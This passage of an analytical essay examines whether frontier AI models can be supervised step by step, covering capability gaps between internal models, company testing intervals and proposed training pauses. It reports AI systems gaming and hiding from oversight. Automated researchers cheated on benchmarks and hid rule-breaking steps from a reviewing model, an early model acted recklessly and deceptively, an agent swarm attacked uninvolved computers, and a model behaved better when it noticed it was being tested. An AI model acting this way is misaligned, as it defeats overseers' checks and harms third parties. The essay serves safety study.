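| Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 | 3 | 49.6% | 6.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | 1 | 49.9% | 7.5 | 35% | 17% |

According to the Arena ratings, supervising Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 is no harder than supervising a copy of Opus 4.6. If the gap is measured in ECI points instead, the supervisor's odds fall to roughly 1 to 2 or 1 to 5. If the supervisor had a built-in advantage of 400 points, its chances would rise to 91% with the Arena gap and to 85% or 67% with the ECI gap.

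These percentages are not forecasts. They depend on the assumptions that a pattern found in models from early 2025 still holds for much stronger ones, and that supervising skill depends only on general ability. The slopes used to calculate them are also made up, and the slopes in the four games varied a lot.

Still, the Arena column is clearly less believable. Arena describes its text ranking as a test of everyday chat, and the leading models all answer everyday questions well. The ranking also rewards answers that people like, which isn't the same as ability. GPT-5 ranks 113th, behind a March 2025 version of GPT-4o at 101st. Fable 5.2, one of the top two models on the ECI, is rated a point below Opus 4.6.

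Another Arena ranking, for software questions, puts GPT-6 Astra at 1,527, two points below the cheap model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Ratings were just as close in 2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* rated Claude Opus 4.1 at 1,446 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, at 1,445, though Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.5 points higher on the ECI.

Engels and colleagues knew that Arena ratings were imperfect and suspected they partly reflected people's preferences. The problem has since worsened, because their 14 models ranged from very weak to fairly good, while the models that matter now are all near the top.

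### Does judgment improve with general ability?

In most of the games, the better models were also better Guards. Research judgment doesn't seem to follow this pattern so far. If every kind of supervision did, each newly trusted model would be a better supervisor than the last.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They had Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

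This is a hard judgment for people too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

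The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, even 60% isn't strong evidence of skill, because if all 19 had guessed at random, we would expect the luckiest to score almost 60%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. It also rose, from 46% to 58%, when Fable 5 had to score one proposal at a time, according to Baig and colleagues. Fable 5 got 69% right when the two proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs where both answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had been told not to focus on that. Removing the question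 raised the models' scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the problem may be fixable.

However, judgment didn't consistently improve with general ability. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, even though it was released after Fable 5 and is within a point of it on the ECI. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds, while the models couldn't. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The answers counted as right also only reflect what researchers preferred, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

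*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested a related skill, telling sound research proposals from unsound ones. With ordinary instructions, models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals, whether the labels came from the machine-learning conference ICLR or from experts who had seen only the proposals. When told to be much more critical, models caught about 85% of the unsound proposals. But a combined score that also counts mistakes about sound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so the models probably also began rejecting many sound ones. METR found a similar weakness in its tests, where models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

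### AI researchers with a score to optimize

AI models do much better at safety research when a benchmark can replace judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers with Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

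Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and got the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, using its own results and those of the other four. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

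The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI system tried to provoke bad behavior in long conversations, the trained models did better than before in almost every test.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea didn't improve their results.

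Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was very uneven. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the automated result was the best of about 150 tested methods. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got a score of zero or less. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model. Anthropic adds that the tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would persist through extensive further training.

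The larger problem for stepwise supervision is that the supervisor was mostly stronger than the model it trained. Opus 4.8 was training far weaker models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One early trial came closer to having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, from a line of models smaller than the Opus line, worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it brought that version close to the released model's scores on the same ten problems. This shows that Sonnet 5 could find good training methods. But because benchmark scores were the test of whether those methods worked, the trial doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could judge a stronger model's behavior.

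The automated researchers also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues had another copy of Opus 4.8 review each method's code before it ran, so the supervisor was as capable as the model it supervised. They still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a rule-breaking step from the reviewer.

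A fixed score makes cheating like this easier to define and look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) covers research without one, and argues that it could go wrong even if no model cheats. At any link of the chain, the trusted model and the people working with it could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither can see. They would then fail to align the next model while believing they had succeeded.

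## Is there enough time, and are there enough models in between, to supervise step by step?

AI companies have enough intermediate models to keep most steps fairly small, but they have less and less time to check each one. Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026 scored about 7 points above its best public model on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and staff had another internal model between the two. But Anthropic's last three internal models came only a month or two apart. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed its most worrying behavior only after staff had started using it.

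### The step that matters

In stepwise supervision, people and the strongest model they trust supervise a model that is still in training. The relevant capability gap is between those two models, even if neither is public.

Capability steps between the models a company has internally can be much smaller than those between public releases. During training, a company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and each is usually slightly more capable than the last. If staff test the checkpoints, they can notice a problem while it is small and stop the run. Companies also train models of several sizes with similar methods, so they can try a new method on a small model first. According to 机器之心, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, in ascending order of size, entered the later stages of training in the same batch.

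People still have to test a checkpoint or a smaller model before they can rely on it as a supervisor. It is also trained much like the model it would supervise, so it may share that model's flaws and miss them. Every extra check is another chance to approve a bad model, which is why very small steps did worse than moderate ones in the calculation by Engels and colleagues.

The gap between successive models can also widen when a new pretrained base brings many improvements at once, or when a company that has fallen behind catches up with its competitors in a single release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company holds a model back, the next public release is a bigger change for outside researchers, but not for staff, who can use the unreleased model as an intermediate step.

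### Models that only staff have used

In December 2026, Kaplan published scores for three Claude models that Anthropic had not released. The table lists them below four recent public models, with the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
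| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The size of the step to the November internal model depends on which older model Anthropic's staff trusted. If they trusted the September internal model, the step was 4.5 AECI points. If they trusted only public models, it was 6.9 points from Fable 5.2, or 8.9 from Opus 5.5 if Fable 5.2 was still too new to trust. At Anthropic's recent pace of 27 to 29 points a year, these steps are roughly two, three and four months of progress.

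The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. This may be because Fable 5.2 came from the same pretrained base and gained the extra points in later training. If so, staff had an early version to study before the release.

OpenAI also has a stronger model than it has released. Its internal model from November had a loss of 0.732 on the company's code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss of OpenAI's models on this code has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, so the internal model was about two months ahead.

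Anthropic's staff had six weeks to learn from Mythos Preview before the public heard of it. They began using an early version on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic published the system card on April 7. Customers waited another nine weeks for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

Before giving staff the early version, Anthropic tested its alignment for 24 hours. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, describes about a dozen parallel assessments involving staff from alignment, interpretability and security. The assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviors, which appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the company's main worry was long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test in advance.

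The intermediate versions helped reveal problems before the final model was finished. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behavior. But staff found the problems by using a model that had passed its review. With a much more capable model, internal use could itself be dangerous.

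### How often companies check

In their first safety frameworks, AI companies specified how far a model could progress before the next round of tests for dangerous abilities. They measured this progress partly in effective computation, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method gives the same result with half the computation, adopting it doubles the effective computation of a training run.

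Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

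Earlier we saw that ten times the computation adds roughly 9 ECI points. An increase by a factor of k therefore adds about

$$9\log_{10} k \text{ ECI points}$$

The table applies this formula to the intervals and shows how long each one lasts if the ECI record rises by 14 points a year.

| Interval | ECI points | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold increase | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Fourfold increase | 5.4 | 4.6 |
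| Sixfold increase | 7.0 | 6 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 3 |
| Six months | 7.0 | 6 |

Only OpenAI's twofold interval is close to the typical two-point step between record holders. A model typically holds the record for seven weeks, and a six-month interval is more than three times as long. At Anthropic's recent pace, capability rises by about 14 AECI points in six months, about twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model.

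The conversion is rough because it comes from a few families of Meta's models. Effective computation is also hard to estimate, because a company has to work out how much computation its new methods save. Ho and colleagues estimated that new methods reduce the computation needed sixfold each year. At that rate, a company that never enlarged its training runs would still increase its effective computation by a full fourfold interval in about nine months.

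Rules based on raw computation don't capture this progress. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any one training run. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

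The companies later moved away from fixed multiples. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months but kept the fourfold multiple. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the wording of this change because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether it had passed either limit. It calls for a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not specify a multiple. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with agents for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for regular tests and extends some safety reviews to large internal deployments.

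Anthropic replaced its testing intervals with a reporting schedule in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, enough time for the ECI record to rise by 3.5 to 7 points. The reports cover all public models, but internal ones only if Anthropic decides they add significant risk. So Anthropic could start using a model internally and have it help build its successor between two reports.

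Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also has a threshold for the speed of progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic crosses it if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks this has already happened.

### Less time for each step

Small steps don't guarantee enough time to check each model. Suppose a company finishes a model every T weeks, each one s points better than the last, and needs c weeks to decide whether to trust a model. When it finishes a new model, its strongest trusted one is behind by

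$$\text{gap} = s\left\lceil \frac{c}{T} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The gap is one step if the check takes less time than the company needs to finish the next model, and at least two if it takes longer.

At Anthropic, for example, the average step between public models shrank slightly after Claude Opus 4.5, from 3.4 to 3.1 ECI points, but the steps came about every seven weeks instead of every 13. If Anthropic needed ten weeks to trust a model as a supervisor, the supervisor would have been two steps behind each new model instead of one step, and the gap between them would have nearly doubled, from 3.4 points to 6.2.

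A company can respond by checking faster, for example by using AI to run automated audits. But the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview suggests that some problems are hard to find without weeks of real use, and fixing them also takes time.

Extra time is most useful when researchers have relevant models to study. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. Today's models can do both, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The essay was written in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei expected that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take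 over much of the internet.

### Limits on how far models can go

AI companies could gain time by agreeing not to pass a certain capability level until their safeguards are ready. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

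Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss keeps falling at this year's pace from the level of November's internal model, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, both in the first months of 2027. Companies would have to move quickly to agree on a limit before then.

Kaplan welcomes the data but raises three objections to using loss as the measure. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was far more capable. Even at a fixed loss, open-weight models still improve about half as fast as usual, so Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of improvement. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, the ECI record would still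 rise by about 7 points a year, or two points every 14 or 15 weeks.

Companies could also deliberately make their pretraining loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, training partly on another objective, or testing a model on text formatted differently from its training data. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower its ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

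Davidmanheim points out that even if everyone is honest, Anthropic's models will seem closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict. The companies could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text, as long as none of them had trained on it. Mowshowitz cares less about comparing companies at first and thinks the trend within each company's models is already useful.

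Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to cheat. In automated alignment audits of the four models mentioned earlier, misalignment scores fell as size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

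OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of how the models work. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Four models are too few to tell which danger is greater.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measurements, including a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, had already proposed publishing how much of that research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

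### Waiting before the next step

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. It also announces a delay and a waiting period at Anthropic.

The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

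Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group's model may slightly underestimate the effect. The figure is so low largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. By January the company will have better training methods, and the next step could even be larger than it would have been in November. But the estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and staff still get six more weeks to work on security and alignment.

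As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company keeps doing this while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Because the wait applies to each model in turn, it has more effect than a single six-week delay.

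It also fits stepwise supervision better, because it gives people time to find a model's flaws before the model helps build its successor. Fourteen days is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but shorter than the six weeks of internal use before its announcement.

Amodei suggests that the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. Using a model, Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

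A rule like this would need a careful definition of capabilities research. When a trusted model scores its successor's attempts during reinforcement learning, it both supervises the successor and makes it more capable. A strict ban could therefore keep the newest model from supervising the next one and leave that work to an older, weaker model.

In September, Amodei wrote that spending one or two extra years on alignment before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Even the longer waiting period would provide less than half a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.
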